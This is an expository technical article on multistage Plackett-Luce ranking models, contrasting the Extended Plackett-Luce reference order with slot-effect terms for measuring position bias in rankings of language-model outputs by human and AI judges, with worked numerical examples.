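# Estimating position bias in rankings of model outputs with multistage Plackett-Luce models

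## Ranking several responses at once, and the three orders involved

People who build and test language models often need to know which responses to a prompt are better. A common method is to show a ranker several candidate responses in one list and ask for all of them in order, from best to worst. The ranker may be a person or another language model. A model that receives every candidate in a single prompt and returns a ranking or a winner is called a listwise judge. Each of the $K$ responses has a slot, which is its position in the list the ranker reads, and a rank, which is its position in the order the ranker returns. Slot 1 is read first, and rank 1 is the best.

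Position bias occurs when a ranking depends on the order in which the responses are displayed, even though the responses themselves stay the same. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), a study of how well language models control the humour and persuasiveness of their writing, contains a small example. In preliminary trials, a judge model was given all the responses in one prompt, in random order, and ranked them. Because the order was random, the response shown first is on average no worse than the rest, so it should come last about as often as any other. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters put it last in 67% of 75 humour lists, but in only 4% of 75 lists from a setting that combined humour with persuasiveness.

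The Plackett-Luce model, the best-known statistical model for rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices. Some of its extensions add an "order", and whether they can measure position bias depends on which kind of order they add.

### Where the rankings go

Developers use many of these rankings to train reward models, which give each response a single score. They then train a language model to produce responses that score well. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two ways of fitting a reward model to rankings. The developers of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, collected rankings of four to nine responses per prompt and split each ranking into pairs. Nine responses give 36 strongly correlated pairs, and a reward model overfits if these are scattered through its training data. The developers therefore averaged the loss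 over all the pairs from a prompt and made one update. The developers of the Starling models instead used a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which keeps the ranking whole and treats nine responses as eight successive choices rather than 36 comparisons. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of several Plackett-Luce models to such rankings, aiming to serve several objectives at once.

Reinforcement learning can also use the ranks directly. The method in *RankBuffer* (2026) sorts a group of responses from worst to best and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1. In a group of five, moving up one place merely because of its slot would raise a response's reward by 0.5.

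Public leaderboards mostly have users compare two responses at a time. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind one of them, implements the Bradley-Terry model, which is Plackett-Luce for two responses, along with an extension for contextual features. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks data-science agents from users' pairwise choices, adds a term for position preference to the same model. DesignArena's *Methodology* describes a hybrid in which four models compete in each session and five pairwise votes rank them from first to fourth, without the site showing all four together.

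Full lists are more common in research evaluations. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk with four language models side by side and then rank them. They also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same transcripts. Plackett-Luce weights from the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.99, but individual rankings agreed much less. The mean Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones, was 0.22, compared with 0.57 between people's own ratings and rankings. Because the weights pool many lists, they can be nearly right even when individual rankings are poor.

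In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave a language model Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and a pool of candidate responses, and asked which response best accorded with the constitution's principles. They removed that response and asked again, until the ranking was complete. The same language model had scored each response on 89 criteria drawn from the constitution. The researchers fitted a Plackett-Luce model, in which a response's utility is a weighted sum of its 89 scores, to about 800 rankings from each of three language models, over pools of two to nine responses. They used the fitted coefficients as the baseline reward, and used adjusted versions of that reward to select the responses on which they fine-tuned the language model. If a language model's choices depended on the slot in which a response was listed, the coefficients could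 reflect that dependence. For instance, if every pool listed a refusal first, a tendency to pick slot 1 would look like a preference for refusals.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings under a fixed and a balanced ordering within the judge's rubric. The change was cosmetic, but the top response differed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Although this ordering applies to the rubric and not to the list of responses, the resulting rankings feed the same reward models and leaderboards.

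### Display order, reference order and the ranking returned

Suppose a ranker receives three responses, with C in slot 1, A in slot 2 and B in slot 3. The ranker reads all three, decides that A is the best and gives it rank 1. C is plainly the worst, so the ranker gives it rank 3 next. B gets rank 2, the only rank left. The ranker returns A, B, C.

| Order | What it lists | In this case |
|---|---|---|
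| Display order | Responses, slot by slot | C, A, B |
| Reference order | Ranks, stage by stage | 1, 3, 2 |
| Ranking returned | Responses, from rank 1 down | A, B, C |

At each stage, the ranker chooses one of the remaining responses and gives it a rank. The reference order lists the rank assigned at each stage. In the notation of *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings* (2018), $\rho(t)$ is the rank assigned at stage $t$, so here $\rho = (1, 3, 2)$. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020), in *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, call the reference order the choice order. They find it quite plausible that people choose the best and the worst first, then fill in the middle by elimination.

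The reference order contains only ranks, not responses or slots, and it can change while everything else stays the same. The same ranker could have worked from best to worst, with reference order (1, 2, 3), and still have returned A, B, C. The experimenter could also have shown the list as B, C, A and received the same answer through the same stages. If the new display order changes the answer, that is position bias, whatever stages the ranker used.

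The three orders also differ in how much an experimenter knows about them. The experimenter sets the display order and observes the ranking, but usually can't tell the reference order from the answer, because a ranker can arrive at "A, B, C" by filling the places in any order. Some procedures impose a reference order. Gaebler and colleagues made their models choose best first by asking for one winner at a time. Removing each winner shortens the list, so a response's position can change at every stage. In DesignArena's tournament, the winners' bracket settles first place, the losers' bracket settles last place, and the fifth vote separates the two models in between, which amounts to a reference order of (1, 4, 2, 3).

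Part of the confusion comes from the word "position". Statisticians who write about rankings tend to use it for a rank, as when Johnson and colleagues speak of the entity "ranked in position j". In work on AI judges, it normally means a slot in a list. A reader who moves from one literature to the other can easily mistake a parameter about ranks for one about slots.

### The Plackett-Luce model, stage by stage

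The model begins with a single choice. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, trace it to an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce: the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. If the odds between responses $i$ and $j$ are the same in every list, one can write them as a ratio of two fixed positive numbers, $w_i / w_j$. The probabilities over the responses in a set $S$ must add up to 1, and this leaves only one possibility:

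$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

The number $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. Its logarithm $u_i = \log w_i$ is the utility, which can be any real number.

A ranking then follows by repetition. The ranker chooses the best response from all $K$, sets it aside, chooses the best of those left, and so on. Plackett-Luce in its plain form thus has best first as its reference order. The model also keeps the weights the same at every stage, so the probability of a whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of its choices. For a ranking that puts response $r_1$ first, $r_2$ second and so on down to $r_K$,

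$$P(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_K) = \prod_{t=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_{r_t}}{w_{r_t} + w_{r_{t+1}} + \cdots + w_{r_K}}$$

The product stops at $K-1$ because the last stage offers one response only, which the ranker takes with probability 1.

Let A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. At the first stage the weights sum to 7, so the ranker chooses A with probability 4/7. B and C remain, with a total weight of 3, so the ranker chooses B next with probability 2/3. Hence P(A, B, C) = 4/7 × 2/3 ≈ 0.381. The same method gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

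| Ranking | Stage 1 × stage 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 |

Even when A has twice the weight of B and B has twice the weight of C, the ranking A, B, C occurs well under half the time. A single ranking that departs from this order is therefore weak evidence of position bias or anything else.

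With $K = 2$ there is one choice to make, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ above } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry also agree on longer lists. A ranks above B in three of the six rankings in the table, and their probabilities add up to 0.381 + 0.190 + 0.095 ≈ 0.667, which is the Bradley-Terry probability 4/(4 + 2). The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry when one considers only the order of two items and ignores where the others ranked.

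The ranking probabilities depend only on differences between utilities. Adding the same constant to every $u_i$ multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in each fraction. Weights of 40, 20 and 10 therefore give exactly the probabilities in the table. Because rankings alone can't determine the constant, an analyst has to fix it by convention, for example by setting one response's utility to zero or by making the weights sum to 1. Kirk and colleagues set the utility of their unmodified base model to zero for fitting and reported weights that sum to 1: 0.31 for a model fine-tuned to the individual user, 0.30 for one fine-tuned on pooled preferences, 0.22 for the base model and 0.17 for a model that received a description of the user in its prompt. These weights also give the probability for any pairwise comparison. For example, the individually tuned model beats the prompted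 one with probability 0.31/(0.31 + 0.17), or about 0.65.

Fang and colleagues give a second derivation of the Plackett-Luce formula that does not involve stages. Adding an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each utility and sorting the responses by the totals produces rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model exactly. A ranker who scores everything at once and then sorts can therefore produce the same data as one who picks winners one after another, so a good fit does not prove that the ranker worked in stages.

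Luce's axiom is a probabilistic form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that the odds between two responses do not depend on which others are in the list. It simplifies the mathematics but can fail badly. The standard counterexample, the red bus and the blue bus, also applies to model outputs. Suppose the running example gains a response B′, which is B with a few words changed and also has weight 2. A's probability of first place under the model falls from 4/7 (0.571) to 4/9 (0.444). But a ranker who regards B and B′ as the same answer would still put A first in 57% of lists, and the two copies would share B's former portion. Such near-copies are not unusual. Gaebler and colleagues found that repeated sampling from a language model often gave little variation, and they had to add special instructions to get candidates that differed.

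### What the plain model leaves out

The probability 0.381 for A, B, C depends only on the three weights. It is the same whether the responses were displayed as C, A, B or B, C, A, so the plain Plackett-Luce model cannot represent position bias. The effect of the bias on the fitted weights depends on how the experimenter ordered the lists. If every response appears equally often in every slot, no response gains a systematic advantage over another from its position. If A always appeared in slot 1, some of its weight of 4 may be due to the slot, and more rankings from the same display order could not show how much.

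Order can enter the likelihood in more than one way. The Extended Plackett-Luce model, which Mollica and Tardella introduced in *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* (2014), doesn't assume that ranks are assigned from best to worst. It estimates the order in which they are assigned, called the reference order. Another approach adds a slot effect, the amount by which a response's utility rises or falls because of its slot. Position bias concerns slots, whereas the reference order is an order of ranks, so the extended model may not measure position bias even though it is a multistage model that estimates an order. If it does not, which term does?

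## Models in which the order of assigning ranks enters the likelihood

In the plain Plackett-Luce model, the ranker works from best to worst and uses the same weights at every stage. Earlier choices affect later ones only by removing items from the list. Other multistage models relax one or more of these conditions. The Extended Plackett-Luce model allows ranks to be assigned in orders other than best to worst, and comparing it with closely related models helps show what this change can and cannot do.

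### Stagewise models and the direction of ranking

In the 1980s the statisticians Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci kept the stages but dropped Luce's axiom. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, illustrates their model with a starting list of five items, A, B, C, D, E. The ranker moves the best item to the front, then the second best to the next place, and so on, and the model describes how many places each item jumps. The ranking B, D, E, C, A results when B jumps one place, D two, E two and C one. Every ranking corresponds to exactly one series of jumps, so the probabilities of the jumps determine the probabilities of the rankings.

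Fligner and Verducci assume that the jumps are independent. Their free model allows any distribution of jumps at each stage. In their stricter φ component model, each extra place multiplies the probability of a jump by a constant factor. Each stage has its own factor, so a ranker can be careful about first place and careless lower down. If all stages have the same factor, a ranking's probability depends only on the total number of places jumped (six in the example). This special case is Mallows's well-known model, in which a ranking is less probable the more pairs it reverses. The starting list represents a consensus about the items and need not be the order in which anyone saw them.

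Fligner and Verducci also defined the forward process, from best to worst, and the backward process, from worst to best. The direction changes the probabilities of the rankings. In the example with weights 4, 2 and 1 for responses A, B and C, a backward ranker chooses the worst response first, so it needs weights for being worst. In a list of two, choosing the worst also determines the best, and the forward and backward probabilities agree for pairs only if the backward weights are the reciprocals, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. To return B, A, C, the backward ranker first picks C as worst, with probability 1/(1/4 + 1/2 + 1) = 4/7, and then A as the worse of A and B, with probability (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3. The product is 0.190, whereas the forward ranker returns B, A, C with probability 0.229.

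| Ranking | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Marden proves that the two columns can agree in every row only if all the weights are equal. If A's weight is set to 1, C's weight must be the square of B's for the ranking A, B, C to have the same probability in both directions. For A, C, B, B's weight must be the square of C's, and only weights of 1 satisfy both conditions. The weights 4, 2, 1 are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4, which meet the first condition but not the second, so the columns agree in the top row of the table but not in the next.

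The pairwise probabilities, however, are the same in both columns. A ranks above B with probability 0.667, B above C with probability 0.667, and A above C with probability 0.8. Nobody could therefore recover the direction from any number of pairwise votes. Only rankings of three or more items provide evidence about it, and their probabilities differ only slightly between the columns, by at most about 0.04 in this example.

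The direction can also be interpreted without stages. If a ranker scores all the outputs at once and sorts them, reversing the skew of the Gumbel errors turns the forward model into the backward one. A data set that favours the backward model may therefore reflect only errors with a long tail on the low side.

### Weights that change from stage to stage

In a 1980 thesis, Silverberg gave each response a separate weight at every stage, which requires $(K-1)^2$ free parameters. *A multistage ranking model* (2000) generalises Luce's model with the same number of parameters, but estimates them from a table of how often each item received each rank instead of by maximum likelihood.

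William Benter, writing in 1994 about computer systems for betting on horse races, used a much cheaper version. As *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* describes it, Benter's model raises the weights at stage $t$ to a power $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S \text{ at stage } t) = \frac{w_i^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j^{\alpha_t}}$$

Since $w_i = e^{u_i}$, the exponent multiplies the utilities. At $\alpha_t = 1$ the stage is ordinary Plackett-Luce, and at $\alpha_t = 0$ the ranker picks uniformly at random. Suppose the ranker of A, B and C has $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.5$. After placing A first, the ranker puts B ahead of C with probability √2/(√2 + 1) = 0.586 instead of 0.667, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C falls from 0.381 to 0.335. The exponent suits rankers who attend to the top of a long list and tire of the rest, as someone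 sorting nine answers to one prompt plausibly would.

Unlike either of these changes, Plackett's own hierarchy of extensions lets the *identity* of an earlier choice matter. Marden calls its members lag models. In a Lag 1 model, the weights at each stage depend on the response chosen just before; in a Lag 2 model, they depend on the last two, and so on. A ranker who has just chosen B and then notices B′, a near-copy, may well put it next. Lag 1 can represent this dependence, which plain Plackett-Luce cannot. The number of free parameters, $K(K-1)\cdots(K-L) - 1$ for a Lag $L$ model, grows quickly with $L$, and at $L = K-2$ the model can reproduce any distribution over rankings.

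| Model | What it adds | Free parameters, $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce (Lag 0) | | 4 |
| Benter | An exponent for each stage after the first | 7 |
| Fligner and Verducci's free model | Any distribution of jumps at each stage | 10 |
| Stage-specific weights | New weights at each stage | 16 |
| Lag 1 | Dependence on the last choice | 19 |
| Lag 2 | Dependence on the last two choices | 59 |
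| Lag 3 | Any distribution over rankings | 119 |

(The count for Benter's model fixes $\alpha_1$ at 1, because otherwise one could halve every exponent and double every utility without changing anything.)

### The Extended Plackett-Luce likelihood

All the extensions in the table still assign ranks from first to last. Mollica and Tardella, in *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data*, kept constant weights and made the order of assignment a parameter. The response chosen at stage $t$ receives rank $\rho(t)$, so it is $r_{\rho(t)}$, and the probability of the ranking is

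$$P(r_1, \ldots, r_K \mid w, \rho) = \prod_{t=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_{r_{\rho(t)}}}{\sum_{v=t}^{K} w_{r_{\rho(v)}}}$$

The denominator sums the weights of the responses that are still unranked. With $\rho = (1, 2, \ldots, K)$ the formula is plain Plackett-Luce, and with $\rho = (K, \ldots, 2, 1)$ it is the backward model. The formula does not include display slots, so it has no separate term for a display effect.

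The extended model gives each ranking the ordinary Plackett-Luce probability of $s_1, \ldots, s_K$, the sequence in which the ranker chose the responses, where $s_t = r_{\rho(t)}$. For instance, if $\rho = (1, 3, 2)$, a ranker who returns A, B, C chose A first, then C, then B. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, plain Plackett-Luce gives the sequence A, C, B a probability of 0.190, so the extended model gives the ranking A, B, C that probability. An analyst who knows the reference order can therefore reorder the columns of the data and run any Plackett-Luce program on the result.

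The new parameter enlarges the family. If $\rho = (2, 1, 3)$ and the first of three items has nearly all the weight, that item comes second almost every time, with the other two equally likely to be above or below it. Forward Plackett-Luce cannot produce this distribution, because an item with a dominant weight comes first, one with a negligible weight comes last, and no weight reliably places an item between two others that are equally likely to come first. Mollica and Tardella show that, for three items, the forward model and the model with $\rho = (2, 1, 3)$ share only the distribution in which all six rankings are equally likely.

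### Searching for the reference order

For a fixed reference order, estimation is routine. *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* uses an iterative method that updates each weight in turn. Let $W_{st}$ be the total current weight of the responses still available at stage $t$ of ranking $s$. With $N$ rankings, the update is

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{N}{\sum_{s}\sum_{t:\, i \text{ available}} 1/W_{st}}$$

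A response that stays in the list until little weight remains accumulates a large denominator, and its own weight shrinks accordingly.

The reference order $\rho$ is hard to choose when there are many responses. Five responses have 120 possible orders, which a computer can try one by one, but ten have 3,628,800 and twenty have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Mollica and Tardella's first algorithm therefore alternated between updating the weights and looking for a better reference order within a limited number of swaps of neighbouring ranks from the current one. Such a search stops when no nearby order is better than the current one.

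Johnson and colleagues found that the likelihood tends to have several peaks that are far apart in the space of permutations. The comparison of forward and backward ranking suggests one reason. Reversing $\rho$ and taking the reciprocals of the weights changes the probabilities only modestly, as it did for A, B and C, so when a reference order fits well, its reverse will often fit well too. The reverse is also the order furthest from the original, so a local search would have to pass through many intermediate orders to get from one to the other.

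In *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the constrained Extended Plackett-Luce model*, Mollica and Tardella (2018) reasoned that people usually have a clearer view of what they like most and least than of the middle. They therefore allowed only orders in which each stage fills either the best or the worst rank still open. Each stage but the last is a choice between two ranks, which leaves $2^{K-1}$ orders for $K$ items, or 16 for five items and 512 for ten. They estimated the order and the weights with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits each combination of the two in proportion to its probability given the data. The algorithm proposes a new order and new weights together, because weights that fit one order seldom fit another, and changing the order alone rarely worked. It draws the rank to be filled first, proposes weights close to the observed frequencies of the items at that rank,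 and then builds the rest of the order.

In *Bayesian analysis of ranking data with the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, Mollica and Tardella used a later version that dropped the constraint and allowed all $K!$ orders. They simulated 100 data sets for each of several sizes and counted how often the most probable reference order was the true one.

| | 50 rankings | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
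| $K = 5$ | 48% | 79% | 97% | 100% |
| $K = 10$ | 1% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| $K = 20$ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 76% |

These data came from the model itself, so the table shows the best case. Even so, 200 rankings of ten items would usually give the wrong order, although the estimate tended to get closer to the truth with more data.

Johnson and colleagues also kept the full space, but ran several Markov chains. One chain uses the true likelihood. The others use the likelihood raised to a power $1/T$ with $T$ greater than 1, which flattens the peaks so that a chain can move between them more easily. At intervals the algorithm proposes that two chains exchange their current orders and weights, which lets the first chain jump to a distant peak. One of the moves within a chain reverses the whole reference order. In their simulations, 200 rankings of ten items were enough to put nearly all the probability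 on the true order. That is much better than the 20% in the table, but they drew only one set of weights and one order for each $K$. The result depends heavily on the weights drawn, because, as Mollica and Tardella point out, similar weights make the reference order harder to identify and equal weights make it impossible.

### Sports and songs

In one data set, 130 students at the University of Illinois ranked seven sports by preference, and a preliminary analysis split them into two clusters. For the 68 students in the second cluster, who preferred individual sports to team sports, Mollica and Tardella estimated the reference order as (5, 6, 4, 7, 3, 1, 2). The extended model scored 1,021 on a criterion that balances fit against complexity, where lower is better, compared with 1,084 for the backward model and 1,125 for the forward model.

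The constrained version had given a different result. For the corresponding cluster, which had 71 students, Mollica and Tardella obtained the order (1, 2, 3, 7, 4, 5, 6) with probability 0.66. Taken literally, this means the students named their three favourites first and then the worst, whereas in the other analysis they began with fifth place and left the top two for last. The clusters were not quite the same, but the main difference is that the constrained model does not allow the order that begins with fifth place.

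Johnson and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which students ranked five words (score, instrument, solo, benediction and suit) by how strongly they associated each with the word "song". Using 83 complete rankings, they estimated a probability of 0.992 that the reference order was (3, 2, 1, 4, 5). Nearly all the remaining probability, 0.008, went to its reverse, (5, 4, 1, 2, 3). The run took about 18 seconds.

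Mollica and Tardella (2018), in *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings*, had already noticed that their constrained sampler behaved badly on the song rankings, and conjectured that the extended model was wrong for these data. Johnson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the constrained model must fill either the best or the worst rank first, so it could not find an order that starts with rank 3. Their fit also suggests why the data favour such an order. Plain Plackett-Luce misjudged the share of students who put "score" third by 0.34, and filling rank 3 first lets the model make one word likely to be ranked in the middle.

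### A path of decisions or a flexible distribution

Mollica and Tardella interpret the reference order as the sequence in which a person assigns the ranks. They say the model can be used to answer questions such as "What do I start ranking first? The best or the worst?" If this interpretation were correct, the parameter would interest anyone who studies how people or language models arrive at a ranking.

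Johnson and colleagues doubt that the reference order $\rho$ in the extended Plackett-Luce model describes, in general, the order in which ranks are assigned. They fitted the model to the finishing orders of 20 drivers in the 21 races of a Formula 1 season. Nobody assigns ranks in a motor race, yet the extended model described the results much better than the plain one. For Lewis Hamilton, who won 11 races, the extended model predicted about 10 wins and plain Plackett-Luce about 5. The reference order was very uncertain in the early stages, while the last eight stages resembled the backward model, filling eighth place, then seventh, and so on up to first. They prefer to treat the model as a flexible distribution over rankings, in which $\rho$ improves the fit but need not describe how the rankings were produced.

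Mollica and Tardella's own first application supports them. The "rankers" in *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* were blood samples from 67 patients, and the ranks came from sorting how strongly antibodies in each sample bound to fragments of a protein, so there was no path of decisions there either. The song result is also awkward for the path reading, since it would mean that students settled on the third-best word before the best. And Marden thinks it reasonable to suppose that real ranking is a complicated mixture of choices. Someone might pick out the worst item, sort the rest into three groups, and compare pairs within each group, a process that no single sequence of ranks describes.

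A more basic objection concerns the formula, in which the response with the largest remaining weight is always the most likely to be chosen next, whichever rank is being filled. A person who picked the best response and then the worst by a single standard of quality would instead favour high weights for the first choice and low weights for the second. The most natural order that is neither forward nor backward is best, then worst, then middle, so that $\rho = (1, 3, 2)$. Let A be the best response, B the middling one and C the worst. For A, B, C to be the most probable ranking, the weights must decrease in the order of choice, A, C, B, say 4 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B. At the first stage, where the ranker looks for the best response, C then has probability 2/7 and B only 1/7, so the worst response is twice as likely to be chosen as the middling one.

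The path reading therefore makes sense for the forward and backward orders but is doubtful for most others. Recording the sequence in which people place the items and comparing it with the estimate would test this reading, but neither group had such a record. Until someone runs that test, the flexible-distribution reading is safer.

### What the weights mean, and which rankings the model can use

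A large weight means that rankers like the item under the forward order and dislike it under the backward order. Under other orders, it means only that rankers tend to choose the item early in the sequence, for whichever rank they are assigning at that stage. Mollica and Tardella's estimates for the second cluster of students show how confusing this can be. The table lists the sports in order of weight, each with the rank assigned at the corresponding stage of the estimated reference order.

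| Sport | Weight | Stage | Rank filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.319 | 1 | 5 |
| Baseball | 0.264 | 2 | 6 |
| Basketball | 0.158 | 3 | 4 |
| Cycling | 0.091 | 4 | 7 |
| Tennis | 0.080 | 5 | 3 |
| Swimming | 0.050 | 6 | 1 |
| Jogging | 0.037 | 7 | 2 |

The most probable ranking for this group starts with swimming and jogging, the two sports with the smallest weights. Football has the largest weight but comes fifth, and cycling, with a weight in the middle, comes last. A leaderboard that ordered the sports by weight would almost reverse the students' preferences.

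Mollica and Tardella note that the weights are easier to interpret if the first stage fills either the best or the worst rank, and count this among the advantages of their constraint. However, the weights are then proportional to the chances of coming first (or last) and may still mislead about the other ranks, as the example of A, B and C showed. One also cannot average the weights over a Markov chain that moves between reference orders, because the same weight has a different meaning under each order. Johnson and colleagues instead report predictions about observable quantities, such as the probability that a given item receives a given rank. These have the same meaning under every reference order, so averaging them over the chain accounts for uncertainty about the order. Johnson and colleagues also rearrange the weights in their prior distribution for each order so that the ranking they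 expect in advance stays the same.

Finally, the model needs complete rankings. Suppose a ranker sees nine responses and reports only the best three. Under forward Plackett-Luce, the product of the first three factors gives the probability of this partial ranking, because the unranked responses are the ones still available after three choices. If the reference order begins with rank 9, the first factor requires the response in last place, which the ranker didn't report. An analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all 720 ways to order the remaining six responses.

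Lists that contain different selections of items raise a related problem. Plain Plackett-Luce for ten items implies plain Plackett-Luce, with the same weights, for any four of them, so it can combine overlapping lists. The extended model lacks this property. With $\rho = (2, 1, 3)$ and weights 4, 2 and 1, A ranks above B with probability 0.514, although its weight is twice as large, and the reference order cannot be applied to a list containing only A and B, which has no third rank. Data such as InstructGPT's, with four to nine responses per prompt, would need a separate reference order for each list length and a further assumption to connect them.

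## Adding display position to the likelihood

The Extended Plackett-Luce model cannot measure position bias because its likelihood does not include display order. As Johnson and colleagues write it, the likelihood depends only on the rankings returned, the weights and the reference order. If two data sets contain the same rankings but come from different display orders, they therefore give the same likelihood function, the same best-fitting reference order and, with the same prior, the same posterior probabilities.

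A ranker might copy the display order without reading the responses. If the experimenter shuffles A, B and C for every list, all six rankings occur about equally often. Equal weights fit these rankings under any reference order, so the analyst concludes that the ranker has no preference. If the experimenter always shows C, A, B, the ranker always returns that order, and the forward model gives C an overwhelming weight, which suggests that the ranker strongly prefers C. The two fits differ even though the position bias is total in both cases.

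Position bias can still shift the estimated reference order because it changes the rankings collected, but the responses themselves could cause the same shift. An analyst could split the data by display order and fit the extended model to each part. A clear difference between the fits would be evidence of bias, but that evidence would come from splitting the data rather than from the reference order, and plain Plackett-Luce fits would work as well.

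A cruder method is to replace each response's name with its slot number and fit plain Plackett-Luce to the slots. If the lists are shuffled, unequal slot weights indicate position bias, but the method understates the bias because it treats all differences in quality as noise. In the running example, the responses have weights 4, 2 and 1. Suppose that standing in slot 1 multiplies a response's weight by 1.5. Over shuffled lists, the ranker then puts the response in slot 1 first 41.4% of the time, which leaves 29.3% for each of the other slots. The ratio is 1.41 instead of 1.5, and the gap grows as the responses become more unequal. Recovering the 1.5 requires a model with terms for both responses and slots.

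Estimating a position term also requires data that record where each response was displayed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, a model for language models that judge pairs of responses, warn that relabelling the preferred response as "A" erases this information. A file that lists the responses from best to worst also lacks it if the file omits the order in which the ranker read them.

### A constant effect for each slot

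Let $d(i)$ be the slot in which response $i$ stands, and let $\beta_k$ be the slot effect of slot $k$. Adding the slot effect to the utility gives

$$P(i \text{ chosen from } S) = \frac{e^{u_i + \beta_{d(i)}}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{u_j + \beta_{d(j)}}}$$

The rest of the model is unchanged. As with utilities, only the differences between slot effects matter, so the analyst fixes one slot effect at zero or makes them all sum to zero, which leaves $K-1$ new parameters.

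In the running example, only slot 1 has an effect, $\beta_1 = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. When the list starts with A, the weights become 6, 2 and 1, and P(A, B, C) = 6/9 × 2/3 ≈ 0.444. When it starts with C, they become 4, 2 and 1.5, and P(A, B, C) = 4/7.5 × 2/3.5 ≈ 0.305.

| Response in slot 1 | Weights of A, B, C | P(A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 0.444 |
| B | 4, 3, 1 | 0.375 |
| C | 4, 2, 1.5 | 0.305 |

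Without the slot effect, the probability was 0.381. Placing C in slot 1 lowers it at both stages, because C competes with A at the first stage and with B at the second. Placing A in slot 1 raises it only at the first stage, because A is no longer in the list at the second.

Like plain Plackett-Luce, this model does not require the ranker to work in stages. The ranker can instead score every response, with $\beta_{d(i)}$ as part of the score, and then sort them, as when someone slightly overrates whatever comes first. The model also keeps a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the odds between two responses depend only on their own utilities and slots. If a procedure removes each winner and shows a shorter list, as Gaebler and colleagues did, $d(i)$ has to be the slot at the current stage.

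### From home advantage to lists of any length

With two responses, only the difference $\beta = \beta_1 - \beta_2$ matters, and the log-odds that the ranker prefers the response shown first equal that response's utility minus the other's, plus $\beta$. Sports analysts call this the Bradley-Terry model with home advantage. Davidson and Beaver (1977) introduced it in paired comparison, multiplying the weight of one member of each pair by a constant to represent an order effect. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the same model, with a separate constant for each judge, in *DIAL*, a method for calibrating AI judges against people. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) includes a constant for the answer shown first and terms for observable features such as length.

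An effect of log 1.5 means that the ranker picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports position effects of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of text summaries, where a negative sign means a preference for the second summary. If these are log-odds, the models choose the second of two equally good summaries about 53%, 64% and 91% of the time, so the effect in the running example is fairly mild.

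For longer lists, the general form comes from Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*. In their model, the utility of response $j$ in comparison $e$ is

$$u_j + x_{e,j}^\top v$$

where $x_{e,j}$ is a list of numbers describing the circumstances of $j$ in that comparison, and $v$ contains one coefficient for each number. The covariates are "dynamic" because they can change from one comparison to the next while $u_j$ stays the same. Fang and colleagues credit Schauberger and Tutz with a comprehensive framework of this kind in 2019; Dong and colleagues worked out the theory for rankings of more than two items.

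The constant slot effect is a special case. Let $x_{e,j}$ have $K-1$ entries, one for each slot except the last, with a 1 for $j$'s slot and 0 elsewhere. If the ranker reads C, A, B, then C has covariates (1, 0), A has (0, 1) and B has (0, 0). With $v = (\beta_1, \beta_2)$ and $\beta_3 = 0$, the utilities become $u_C + \beta_1$, $u_A + \beta_2$ and $u_B$, as in the slot model. Home advantage, the first example Dong and colleagues give, needs only one entry, which is 1 for the home team and 0 for its opponent. They also prove that covariates that never change add nothing to the fit, because the utilities can absorb them. This applies to the slot indicators if every list has the same display order.

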